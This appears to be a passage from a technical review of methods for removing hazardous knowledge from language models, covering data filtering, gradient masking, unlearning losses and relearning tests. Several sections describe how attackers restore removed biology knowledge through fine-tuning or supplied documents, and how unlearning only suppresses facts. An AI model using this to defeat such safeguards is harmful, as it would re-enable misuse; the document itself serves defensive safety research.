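An alternative to filtering is *gradient routing*, in which a developer trains on the hazardous text but tries to confine what the model learns from it to a small set of parameters, then deletes them. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking and used it to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and hidden units, which process the information at each token. The researchers reserved 1 of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer for biology.

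| Label on the document | Parameters that make the prediction | Parameters that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All | Only the reserved ones |
| Harmless | All except the reserved ones | All except the reserved ones |
| None | All | All |

When a document is labelled hazardous, the training algorithm calculates updates for all parameters but applies only those for the reserved parameters. When a document is labelled harmless, the algorithm switches the reserved parameters off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Documents that the classifier is unsure about have no label, and the model trains on them normally. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

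The method can also limit the damage from unlabelled hazardous documents. Once labelled documents have made the reserved parameters good at predicting hazardous text, similar unlabelled documents mostly update those parameters too. Shilov and colleagues call this *absorption*. They tested for it in a model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. When they turned off all the method's special rules, Spanish text still mainly changed the reserved parameters, while English text mainly changed the others.

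To measure how much knowledge escaped deletion, they left the labels off some of the Spanish stories. In one run, the model trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on only 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the *leakage* was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7 percent. With a data filter, leakage is 100 percent by definition, since the model learns normally from everything the filter misses.

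Leakage fell steadily as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In the largest model, leakage was between 0.5 and 2 percent when at most 40 percent of the Spanish text lacked labels. These are very small models, and a foreign language may be unusually easy to separate because most of its words appear nowhere else.

The Wikipedia experiment used a 254-million-parameter model and a more realistic task. Shilov and colleagues compared their method with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and environmental science. They converted each model's loss into the compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. The table shows how much less this was than the compute used for the ordinary model's full training.

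| Subject | Biology-only filter | Stricter filter | Selective Gradient Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5–6% |

The negative numbers mean the filtered models did better than the ordinary one on general knowledge, because they trained on more of it in place of the removed articles. Masking has no such benefit. Shilov and colleagues report its loss on general knowledge as equivalent to 6 percent of compute in one place and 5 percent in another. But masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than the stricter filter and kept more knowledge of neighbouring subjects.

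Roland and colleagues tested a related method on larger models. It adds a separate module for each hazardous subject, so one training run with four modules gives 16 possible combinations of knowledge. A developer could keep the virology module for a vetted laboratory and delete it for everyone else. When half of the data lacked labels, deleting modules removed more hazardous knowledge than filtering did, though much remained. After deletion, their 800-million-parameter model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as the unfiltered model had after 60 percent of its training, while the model trained on filtered data matched the unfiltered model at 85 percent.

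A simpler approach uses the removed documents to counteract the missed ones. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical documents out of the corpus, then interrupted normal training every 50 steps with one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. In a model with about 1 billion parameters, this raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 4.09, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone. Loss on general text hardly changed, but loss on biology questions rose by 0.59, compared with 0.44 for filtering alone. High loss can mean the knowledge is hidden rather than absent, so the method also needs relearning tests.

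O'Brien and colleagues had less success with false information. They used a language model to write inaccurate versions of the hazard-related papers and added these to the midtraining data. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the trained model's score on the biology exam. They suspect that even false text about biology made the model better at picking plausible-sounding answers.

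### What developers have said about their own filtering

In an experiment at Anthropic, the filter that Chen and colleagues chose modestly reduced a model's accuracy on questions about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. Guessing would score 25 percent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing. It caused no significant loss on tests of prose, code, mathematics or general knowledge. Chen and colleagues describe the model only as medium-sized and do not say how much text the filter removed.

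OpenAI wrote in the documentation for gpt-oss, the downloadable models it released in 2025, that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially hazardous biology. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes this passage and Stella Biderman, one of the Deep Ignorance researchers, who complains that companies are "incredibly secretive" about such work. She attributes the secrecy to competition and concern about copyright. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers mentioned filtering, but none detailed what they removed, how much, or how well the filtering worked.

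The gpt-oss filter may have had little effect. Casper and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wallace and colleagues that found it ineffective. The missing details make it hard to tell why this filter failed when the Deep Ignorance filter succeeded. Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering works better when it covers a whole scientific field than when it targets a niche topic.

Disclosures in 2026 are still brief. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, lists the removal of duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information. It leaves detection tailored to individual harms for future training. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, which describes Roland and colleagues' modules, calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because each version of a model needs its own training run. It adds that Anthropic has not used the modules in any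 released model and may never do so.

### Information supplied in the prompt

Even a model trained on perfectly filtered data can use hazardous information that someone puts in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of the hazard-related papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant summary. A search tool could also supply the information by finding it online.

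*Circuit breaking*, a form of post-training that scrambles how a model internally processes hazardous text, made the models much worse at using the summaries. But no model resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned it on hazardous papers and supplied the summary.

Such an attack has limited value, since someone who can find the right document can also read it without a model. A company that keeps its model on its own servers could even make use of the weakness by training a single filtered model and giving trusted researchers access to a database of the papers it filtered out.

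Once anyone can download a model, its developer can't control what goes in the prompt. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien worries that companies treat filtering as a robust solution for such models. O'Brien expects aggressive filtering may work for a while but will fail as models become more capable, and wants developers to invest in ways to stop a model from reasoning about hazardous material even when it appears in the prompt.

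## Unlearning facts that were seen often and facts that were seen rarely

Filters miss some documents, so a developer may have to remove knowledge that a model has already learned. Facts that appeared often in the training data are generally harder to unlearn than rare ones. But frequent facts also tend to appear in more wordings and have more links to other knowledge, so it is less clear how much of the difficulty comes from frequency itself.

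### How unlearning methods work

Most methods train the model further on a loss with two parts:

total loss = forget loss + *α* × retain loss.

The forget loss is an average over the forget set, and it falls as the model becomes less likely to give the unwanted answers. The retain loss is an average over the retain set, and it rises if the model gets worse at predicting text it should still know. The constant *α* sets the balance between the two losses. If *α* is too small, the model may lose unrelated abilities, and if it is too large, the model may keep the facts the developer wants to remove. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss.

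*Gradient ascent* runs ordinary training in reverse. If a model gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.9 when asked for the capital of Canada, each step changes the parameters to lower that probability. The method has no built-in stopping point, so once the probability has fallen to 0.01, the next step pushes at least as hard towards 0.001. This can damage the rest of the model without removing much more of the fact. Researchers call the version with a retain loss *gradient difference*.

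*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) weakens the push as the answer becomes less likely. It adapts a post-training method that uses pairs of better and worse answers, but trains only on the worse ones. As Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026), in *The Silence of the Facts*, write it, the forget loss for one answer is

(2/*β*) × log(1 + *r*^*β*),

where *r* is the answer's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, and *β* is a constant that they set to 1. With that setting, the push is 2*r*/(1 + *r*) times as strong as in gradient ascent. It therefore starts at full strength, falls to 18 percent when the answer is a tenth as likely as it was, and falls to 2 percent when it is a hundredth as likely. A variant called SimNPO leaves out the comparison with the original model and adjusts for the length of the answer.

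*Refusal training* teaches the model to reply "I don't know" to questions in the forget set, which lowers the probability of the real answer only as a side effect.

As a model reads a text, each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers that the next layer uses. *Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on these numbers. On text from the forget set, training moves them towards a fixed list of random numbers, so that later layers get little useful information. On text from the retain set, training keeps them close to those of the original model.

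### A tenfold difference in exposure

Krishnan and colleagues tested the effect of repetition with their invented biographies, in which one group of people appears ten times as often as the rest. They used 10,000 people and models with 20 to 210 million parameters. To learn how to answer questions, the models also trained on questions about half of the people, none of them in the frequent group. By the end of training, the models could complete almost any biography and scored about 80 percent on questions about the other half of the people. Scores were similar for the frequent and rare groups, so questions alone would not have shown the difference in repetition.

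The researchers then unlearned one kind of fact at a time, such as people's employers, for either the frequent group or a rare group of the same size. They used only questions and answers for unlearning and kept the biographies as a separate test. The scores measure how much the model's words overlap with the correct answer.

In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent lowered the score on questions about employers to below 20 percent for both groups. But when given a biography up to the point where the employer should appear, the model scored about 20 points higher for the frequent group than for the rare one. The model had therefore retained more knowledge about the frequent group, even though its answers were suppressed equally for both. The larger models also retained more about the frequent group, as did models unlearned with SimNPO.

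After unlearning, larger models kept more of the biographies while losing the answers to the questions. Some of the apparent forgetting was a general loss of skill at answering questions, because scores for people in neither the forget set nor the retain set fell by 25 percent on questions but only 10 percent on biographies.

Refusal training was an exception to the frequency effect, because it removed almost none of the frequent or rare facts. Biography scores never fell below 98 percent. The pretraining data did not contain "I don't know", and Krishnan and colleagues think the models very likely just memorized it as a reply. A developer who tested the models only with questions could mistake that reply for successful unlearning.

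### Generated answers and true-or-false judgements

Krishnan and colleagues tested unlearning of real facts in a post-trained version of OLMo-7B, using three sets of questions about capitals, authors and a mixture of Wikipedia facts. They unlearned 100 facts from either the high-frequency or the low-frequency group and used the middle group as the retain set. Typical counts in the high-frequency group were at least a hundred times those in the low-frequency group.

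The unlearned model was tested in two ways. In the first test, it had to generate the answer to a reworded question. In the second, it was given the question together with the answer, and the test compared the probabilities it assigned to "True" and "False".

When unlearning reduced general ability by the same amount, generated answers about frequent facts usually worsened less than those about rare facts. Even when answers about frequent facts got much worse, the true-or-false score for those facts stayed at 99 percent or above. Scores for rare facts fell more on both tests in every experiment.

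The two tests can give different results because generating an answer is harder than recognizing one. To generate "Ottawa", the model has to make it the most likely continuation, which the forget loss prevents. To judge the answer, it only has to give "True" a higher probability than "False", a choice the unlearning never trained it on. A model that judges the answer correctly still has the fact in some form.

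The same mismatch can hide damage to knowledge the model should keep. Unlearning made the model worse at generating answers to unrelated questions, but its scores hardly changed on short versions of two multiple-choice tests that compare probabilities. A developer should therefore use both kinds of test on the forget set and on the knowledge to be kept.

### Whether frequency is the cause

Frequent facts in OLMo's training data differ from rare ones in more than their counts. For example, the capital of Canada appears in more wordings, and alongside more other subjects, than the capital of a small island state. The experiment with invented people avoids most of these differences, so it is the best evidence that exposure matters. But the additional biographies used newly drawn sentence templates, so the frequent group had both more text and more varied text. Since varied wording helps a model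 recall facts, it could also make them harder to remove. A cleaner test would repeat one fixed biography ten times for some people and use ten different versions for others.

Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, studied how a fact's connections to other knowledge affect unlearning. They built one network of the characters, places and objects in the Harry Potter books and another from Wikipedia articles on US senators, linking names that appear together. They then scored each question by the names in it. A mention counts as

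0.85^*h*,

where *h* is the number of links between that name and the nearest central figure. Harry Potter himself would count as 1, and a character two links away as 0.72. A question that mentions many well-connected names therefore gets a high score.

Before unlearning, four models with 2.7 to 13 billion parameters answered high-scoring questions correctly more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. Training the models to continue text about the subject with generic alternatives left a weaker positive correlation of 0.16 to 0.33. Gradient ascent, combined with a penalty for changing predictions on other text, made the correlation negative in all eight combinations of model and subject (−0.14 to −0.25), so better-connected facts were now less likely to survive.

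This seems to contradict the finding that gradient ascent has more trouble with frequent facts. The content of the forget sets may explain the difference. Shah and colleagues unlearned a whole subject, so most facts linked to a well-connected one were in the forget set too. They suggest that these facts share parameters, which gradient ascent updates repeatedly. Krishnan and colleagues removed individual facts whose linked facts were mostly outside the forget set. Links between facts might therefore speed up forgetting when a developer removes the linked facts as well, and hinder it when the developer wants to keep them.

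An earlier experiment on image classifiers fits the second half of this explanation. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (2024), Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues varied how similar the classifier's representations of the forget set were to its representations of the retain set. All the methods they tested did worse when the representations were more similar.

Shah and colleagues also tried to show that connections cause the difference by rewriting questions to mention more or fewer connected names while asking for the same fact. Adding names raised the share of correct answers from 11 to 69 percent after the generic-alternatives method, but lowered it from 13 to 4 percent after gradient ascent. However, rewriting a question changes the clues in the prompt, not the fact's place in the training data. Also, before the rewriting, the models unlearned with gradient ascent answered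 37 percent of the chosen high-scoring questions correctly and only 13 percent of the low-scoring ones, the opposite of what the negative correlation predicts. The correlation explains at most about 6 percent of the variation in recall. The reversal between methods is therefore a reason to test each one separately, but it does not reliably predict which facts will survive.

Other differences in difficulty have nothing to do with pretraining frequency. Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, worked mainly with TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors that researchers teach to a model by fine-tuning. They first ran trial unlearning several times to find facts that were consistently easy or hard to remove. They then traced the *circuit* for each group, meaning the connections inside the model that contribute most to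 its answers. For any other fact, they compare its circuit with these two references:

difficulty = (1 − *s*_E) / ((1 − *s*_E) + (1 − *s*_H)),

where *s*_E is the similarity to the easy circuit and *s*_H the similarity to the hard one. If the similarities are 0.8 and 0.4, the difficulty is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.6), or 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Cheng and colleagues used the score to choose new forget sets and applied four unlearning methods to them. They measured success as 100 minus the model's score on the forget set. Average success was 57.8 for TOFU's standard forget set, 61.1 for the easy set and 43.7 for the hard one. The hard facts relied more on later layers, close to the model's output, and their circuits were spread over more connections. Unlearning them also damaged the retained facts more.

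The score predicts difficulty before the main unlearning run, but calculating it requires the trial runs and a lot of computation to trace circuits. Its correlation with an earlier difficulty score, which measures how much small parameter changes alter the model's predictions, is −0.27, and two measures of the same thing should agree much better. Cheng and colleagues did not compare their score with counts from a pretraining corpus, so it is still unknown whether frequent facts have the circuits they associate with difficulty.

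Citation counts also provide some evidence. In *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took claims from scientific papers in a public pretraining corpus and wrote two sets of questions about each claim. They unlearned one set and used the other to check whether this had removed the claim itself.

Unlearning usually did not carry over to the second set of questions. Gradient difference reduced the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model's exact answers from 94 to 58 percent on the first set of computer science questions, but only from 89 to 88 percent on the second. NPO did carry over to the second set of medical questions in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, where exact answers fell from 56 to 15 percent. But the model's MMLU score also fell, from 65 to 47 percent, so general damage accounted for much of the drop in exact answers.

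Some computer science papers had errors in both sets of questions, while others had errors only in the set that the researchers had unlearned. The first group had a lower median citation count in nine of twelve comparisons. Citations are a rough proxy for how often a claim appears in the corpus, so this is consistent with rare claims being easier to remove. The number of questions may also have contributed, because a paper with more questions has more chances to show an error in both sets. The ten papers with the most errors averaged 28 questions each, about twice the average for all the papers.

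The answer also depends on what the developer means by unlearning. Zhao and colleagues wanted the unlearned model to match one retrained without the forget set. They found this harder, for most methods, when the model had strongly memorized the examples, meaning that its predictions on them depended on having trained on them. By that standard, a single article about a frequent fact is easy to unlearn, but removing the fact itself requires counteracting every article that states it.

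### Pretrained and fine-tuned knowledge

Many benchmarks follow TOFU in fine-tuning a model on invented facts and then testing how well unlearning methods remove them. This gives researchers full control over what the model has seen, but it also makes the task easier, according to *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (Chew, Lu and colleagues, 2026). They studied two vision-language models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and compared real faces and landmarks that the models knew from pretraining with invented ones added by fine-tuning. With the same unlearning method and settings, fine-tuned knowledge collapsed within one pass through the forget set, while pretrained knowledge declined much more slowly.

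They also give a mathematical argument for the difference. A developer can always remove fine-tuned knowledge at no cost to other knowledge, by restoring the parameters from before the fine-tuning. Pretrained knowledge has no such earlier version to return to. Suppose that the developer wants to lower the model's score on the target facts by *γ*. Under the proof's assumptions, the loss of other knowledge is then at least

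*aγ*² − *bγ*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model, and the result is greater than zero. Doubling the required forgetting more than doubles this minimum cost. The proof does not say how large the cost is for a real model.

The effect of a fact's frequency on unlearning also depends on whether the model learned the fact only in pretraining or was also fine-tuned on it. In *Anatomy of Unlearning*, Borisiuk, Savchenko and colleagues (2026) chose questions about cities that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model could already answer, and measured popularity by the number of Wikipedia language editions and sister sites that cover the names involved. They applied unlearning to the original model and to a copy first fine-tuned on the same questions. The table shows the percentage of answers that another language model judged correct before and after unlearning with NPO.

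| Facts to remove | Model | Target facts | Other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Original | 58 → 35 | 84 → 75 |
| Popular | Original | 92 → 79 | 84 → 82 |
| Rare | Fine-tuned first | 77 → 52 | 86 → 83 |
| Popular | Fine-tuned first | 86 → 28 | 86 → 68 |

In the original model, accuracy fell by 23 points on rare facts and 12 on popular ones, in line with the results from OLMo-7B. In the fine-tuned copy, accuracy fell much more on popular facts than on rare ones, but it also fell by 18 points on facts the model should have kept. A benchmark built on fine-tuning could therefore reverse the apparent effect of frequency.

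The result here also depends on the score used. The original model's word-overlap score on the popular facts rose from 0.77 to 0.92 during unlearning, which Borisiuk and colleagues read as accidental relearning. But its judged accuracy fell over the same period. Perhaps its answers became more similar in form to the reference answers while more of them became wrong.

Borisiuk and colleagues recommend fine-tuning a model on the forget set before unlearning that set, because this makes the results more predictable. Developers should be cautious about this advice, since the fine-tuning might give the model a second, easily removed way to produce the answers. Unlearning could then remove only that second way and leave the pretrained knowledge in place, so the method needs a relearning test.

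The same issue affects the experiments in *The Silence of the Facts*, which fine-tuned every model on all 11,600 facts before unlearning the rarest or the most popular ones. Before fine-tuning, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.05 on the rare facts and 0.54 on the popular ones. The comparison is therefore largely between facts the model had just learned and facts it already knew. In a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, gradient ascent lowered the score on rare facts from 0.46 to 0.25, but the score on popular facts only from 0.91 to 0.85. Frequency and the stage of training at which the model learned the facts could both have contributed to that gap.

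Success on a benchmark like TOFU is thus weak evidence that a method can remove what a model learned in pretraining. A better benchmark would use facts that appeared a known number of times in the pretraining data and test them with new questions. It would also tune each method separately. When Chew and colleagues compared RMU with a form of gradient ascent, RMU was clearly better at one learning rate but clearly worse at a rate five times higher.

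### Damage to similar knowledge

Wei and colleagues used the Hubble models to test how precisely unlearning methods can remove pretrained text. They took the book passages and invented biographies that they had inserted 256 times into the 8-billion-parameter model's 500-billion-token corpus and split them in half. The methods had to remove one half and leave the other intact. The target scores for the half to be removed were those of the model trained without the inserted texts.

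The experiments used RMU and a related method, which both change the model's internal states, and SatImp, which gives some tokens more weight than others. The goal was to remove the first half completely without affecting anything else. SatImp came closest, but every method made the model worse on the half it was meant to keep and on other held-out text. These runs used ordinary Wikipedia text as the retain set. Using the passages to be kept instead did not solve the problem, and RMU and the related method did worse with that retain set.

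All the target passages in this benchmark had 256 copies, so it does not compare unlearning across frequencies. Hubble's less repeated texts would allow that comparison, but only where the model memorized them.

In *The Silence of the Facts*, Borisiuk and colleagues compared the damage from removing popular facts with the damage from removing rare ones. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with gradient ascent on a tenth of their questions and measured its scores on other questions.

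| Knowledge to be kept | After removing popular facts | After removing rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| All retained facts | 41% | 87% |
| Facts with the same subject as a removed one | 32% | 84% |
| Facts with the same answer as a removed one | 56% | 77% |

After unlearning, the model could even produce answers that lacked a sensible form, such as "LaBaguette" for the capital of France. The fine-tuning may again explain part of the difference between the columns, but the damage to facts about the same subjects is what one would expect if popular facts share more of the model's parameters.

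Documents in a real forget set also contain facts that appear elsewhere. *DUSK* (2026) is a benchmark that mixes such shared facts with facts found only in the forget set. On this benchmark, nine recent methods often removed the wording of the documents, but they either erased the shared facts too or failed to forget the unique ones.

### Adjusting the method to the frequency

A developer can begin by dividing the forget set into groups of items that appeared about equally often in the pretraining data and testing each group separately. An average over the whole set can hide failures. In *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own*, Bărbulescu and Triantafillou (2024) tried to make a 1.3-billion-parameter model unlearn 32 memorized passages. They scored each passage by the fraction of its tokens that the model predicted correctly, and applied gradient ascent until the average fell to 33 percent,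 the level for text the model had never seen. Five passages still scored above 60 percent, and eight scored below 10 percent. The low scores are also a problem, because unusually poor predictions on a passage may reveal that someone removed it.

Their solution, *selective gradient ascent*, avoids further updates on passages that the model has already forgotten. It trains only on passages whose memorization exceeds a chosen limit, and measures every passage again after each round. Once no passage exceeds the limit, it continues with the most strongly memorized ones until average memorization is low enough. Zhao and colleagues similarly improved unlearning in image classifiers by dividing the forget set into more uniform groups and handling each group separately.

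For rare facts, the developer can start with a low learning rate and few passes, and stop once the model fails on both the training questions and new wordings of them. Frequent facts will probably need stronger updates and more questions. For these, the retain set should include other facts about the same subjects, and the developer should keep some of those facts out of training to measure the damage to related knowledge. No published formula converts a fact's frequency into the right learning rate or number of passes, so each group needs its own trial runs.

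Suppose the forget set for a nerve agent contains 30 details that appear in a few documents each and 10 that appear in thousands. The developer could unlearn the 30 rare details first and check what else the model has lost. If the 10 frequent ones are ordinary chemistry that any textbook contains, removing them would probably erase a lot of legitimate knowledge and do little to prevent misuse. If they are dangerous, and the model can still complete or recognize them after strong unlearning, the safer choice is to filter the corpus again and retrain.

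## Testing whether removed knowledge stays removed

When a model stops answering a question after unlearning, the fact may be gone or only suppressed. The difference matters most for models that anyone can download, because further training can undo suppression, sometimes by accident.

### Suppression and removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by imagining that the fact had been different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose that it dated from 1949 and that the training text gave that year instead. If unlearning removes the year completely, the finished parameters should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, removal requires

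*I*(*U*(*θ*); *Y*) = 0.

Here *Y* is the correct answer, and *θ* and *U*(*θ*) are the model's parameters before and after unlearning. The *mutual information* *I* is the number of bits of information that one quantity provides about another. The definition applies only to facts that a model could not predict from the rest of its training data.

Calculating this quantity directly is impractical for a large model, so researchers use relearning tests, which measure how quickly further training restores the fact. The best comparison is a model with the same design and training, except that its corpus never contained the material.

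After unlearning, a model can give nearly the same outputs as one that never saw the removed data, yet relearn that data much faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a reference model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the reference's probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs were almost identical. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to imitate the same reference learned Korean about as slowly as the reference did. The bilingual model's parameters must have kept something useful for Korean that did not show in its outputs.

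### The test in order

The developer starts by asking about each removed fact in several wordings, formats and languages. In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) estimated how far unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" in English would carry over to other languages. They compared the parameter updates for each version in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The estimate was 54 percent for German and 48 percent for Spanish, but 16 percent for Russian and 4 percent for Portuguese. A test in English alone could therefore miss a fact that the model can still state in Portuguese.

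The developer then measures the probability that the model gives the right answer. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) compares this only with the probabilities of other plausible answers to the same question. Suppose a question has eight plausible answers, and the model gives the right one a probability of 0.002 and the other seven a total of 0.001. The model will almost never state the right answer. But the right answer has two thirds of the eight answers' combined probability, and it would have only one eighth if the model were guessing among them, so the model still has the fact.

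A high loss on the removed subject can be just as misleading. Glarou and Jaggi tried two configurations of the training algorithm in their method for suppressing medical knowledge during pretraining. In a 113-million-parameter model, one raised the loss on medical papers by 10.99 and the other by only 0.47. Both models then needed about the same amount of medical text to recover.

The next step is further training on unrelated text. If a fact returns after training on text that does not contain it, the parameters must have still held it. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the models with circuit breaking quickly regained their knowledge of hazardous biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. The unrelated text should include sentences built like those in the forget set, because *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) points to similar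 sentence structure, rather than topic, as the main influence on how much knowledge a text brings back. Each text should also get the same number of training steps, since with a fixed number of epochs the larger texts get more updates.

The developer then trains the model on related text, starting with facts of the same kind that are not in the final test and ending with the removed facts. The reference model has to go through the same training, because training on the removed facts would teach them to any model. The developer should repeat the training at several learning rates and use each model's fastest recovery, so that a badly chosen rate does not make the removal look durable.

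The comparison between the two recovery curves can be expressed as

savings = 1 − *T*_unlearned / *T*_reference,

where *T* is the number of tokens each model needs to reach a chosen score. If the unlearned model needs 10 million tokens and the reference needs 40 million, the savings are 75 percent, and much of the knowledge was probably still there. Savings near zero are consistent with removal. The idea comes from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who in 1885 used faster relearning to detect memories that a person could no longer recall.

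The models' starting points also affect the relearning curves. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) recommends comparing two unlearning methods on models that have nearly the same accuracy on the forget set before relearning begins. General ability matters too. In *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026), a model unlearned with SCRUB recovered the forgotten material within five epochs but scored zero on the material it should have kept.

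Relearning at about the same speed as the reference does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because learning speed also depends on properties of the parameters unrelated to stored facts. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes rescaling some of an unfiltered model's parameters without changing its outputs, which made it learn more slowly than a filtered model.

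Few developers can afford to train a second large model as a reference. A cheaper check is to invent facts of the same kind as the removed ones and include them in the relearning text. If the model learns the removed facts faster than the invented ones, it probably still held part of them. Developers can also train two smaller models, one with the material and one without it.

### Training on some removed facts to bring back others

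Deeb and Roger introduced the test on related facts in 2024, when it was unclear whether unlearning methods removed information or only hid it. They chose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, such as the years of major events in the 20th century, and split them into five parts of 157 questions. They unlearned all five parts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, trained it again on four of them, and tested it on the fifth. Their measure was

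recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model,

with both accuracies measured on the fifth part, after the same training on the other four.

The researchers tested gradient difference, RMU and training on incorrect answers, and kept only the versions that lost at most 5 percent of their accuracy on other material. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88 percent in every case. The rate would be above zero even after complete removal, because guessing on four-option questions scores 25 percent. If the original model scored 70 percent, complete removal would give a recovery rate of 25/70, or 36 percent.

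The results differed for invented birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. The recovery rate was below 35 percent after unlearning with gradient difference or training on incorrect answers, but still high after RMU. This is another reason to distrust benchmarks that teach a model new facts and then remove them.

Two further experiments checked the test itself. In the first, a model that had never seen the birthdays was trained on some of them and scored at most 31.2 percent on the others, so learning one birthday hardly helps with another. The second used a model that was certain to retain the facts after unlearning. The researchers taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then ran unlearning only on the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell from 98 to 35 percent, and training on other birthdays brought it back to 83 percent.

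A low recovery rate is weaker evidence that knowledge was removed than a high rate is that it was only hidden. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, training on some facts might not reveal the others. Even so, later methods have often failed the test. In *Erase or Hide?* (2025), five unlearning methods reduced a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on the forget set to zero, but retraining on 10 or 30 percent of the set brought back a substantial part of the rest.

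### Attempts at durable removal

*Distillation* trains one model to imitate another's probabilities. A model that started from random parameters had learned Korean as slowly as the reference, so Lee and colleagues tried applying unlearning to a model and then distilling it into a randomly initialized one. The new model learned the skills they wanted to keep. It relearned the removed skills much more slowly than the unlearned model did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a reference trained on perfectly filtered data.

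The result depends on how well the first step worked. In an arithmetic experiment, the aim was to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. RMU left the model with 62 percent accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8 percent on those to remove. Training the model towards uniform guesses worked better, with 80 and 1.3 percent, and the distilled version of that model was also harder to retrain.

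Distilling into a fresh model takes a lot of compute, so Lee and colleagues also developed a partial version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model with random noise and then repairs it by distillation:

*θ*_damaged = (1 − *α*) × *θ*_unlearned + *αβN*.

*N* is a set of random parameters and *β* is the scale of the noise. *α* ranges from 0, which leaves the model unchanged, to 1, which replaces it entirely with noise. Raising *α* makes the removal more durable but the repair longer. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent as much compute. It needed labels for only 0.01 percent of the pretraining data.

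UNDO also slowed the return of hazardous knowledge in Gemma 2, a released model with 2 billion parameters, but lowered its MMLU score by 4.88 percent on average. Lee and colleagues suspect the repair was too short, since it used text equivalent to only 0.015 percent of the original corpus.

Sondej and Yang instead changed the unlearning updates. They argue that unlearning a fact usually also damages general patterns that many facts share. By their estimate, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France affects the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain 84 percent as strongly. Training on related text repairs the shared patterns, which also restores the removed fact. Their method, *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations* (CIR), identifies the patterns in the model's internal signals that are most common across texts. It removes them before calculating each update, so that the update mainly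 affects what is specific to the fact.

They tested CIR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with questions related to biological weapons and cyberattacks, and stopped unlearning once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1 percent. As in Deeb and Roger's test, they then trained the model on four fifths of the facts for 100 epochs and tested it on the rest. CIR's lasting reduction in accuracy was 80 times as large as circuit breaking's for biology and 30 times as large for cybersecurity, even though they had let circuit breaking raise the loss by 3 percent. CIR took less than three seconds per fact on one graphics processor.

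The 80-fold ratio is partly due to the older method's poor performance. Accuracy can fall by at most 75 points, from a perfect score to guessing, so circuit breaking's lasting drop must have been less than one point. The test set was also small, with a fifth of the questions, or about 22 in biology and 33 in cybersecurity. Sondej and Yang did not compare the model with one that had never learned the facts, or report how fast it relearned the removed facts themselves. Removing a whole field would require unlearning far more facts.

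### Relearning after filtering and masking

Models trained on filtered data have resisted relearning removed knowledge the longest. O'Brien and colleagues trained their 6.9-billion-parameter models on hazard-related papers for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, and report that those pretrained on filtered data remained substantially resistant. Casper and colleagues estimate that the best unlearning methods withstand only several hundred steps when independent researchers test them. They say even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, though O'Brien and colleagues' longest runs took about 17 hours on two chips. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether finding suitable text is a greater obstacle than paying for the training.

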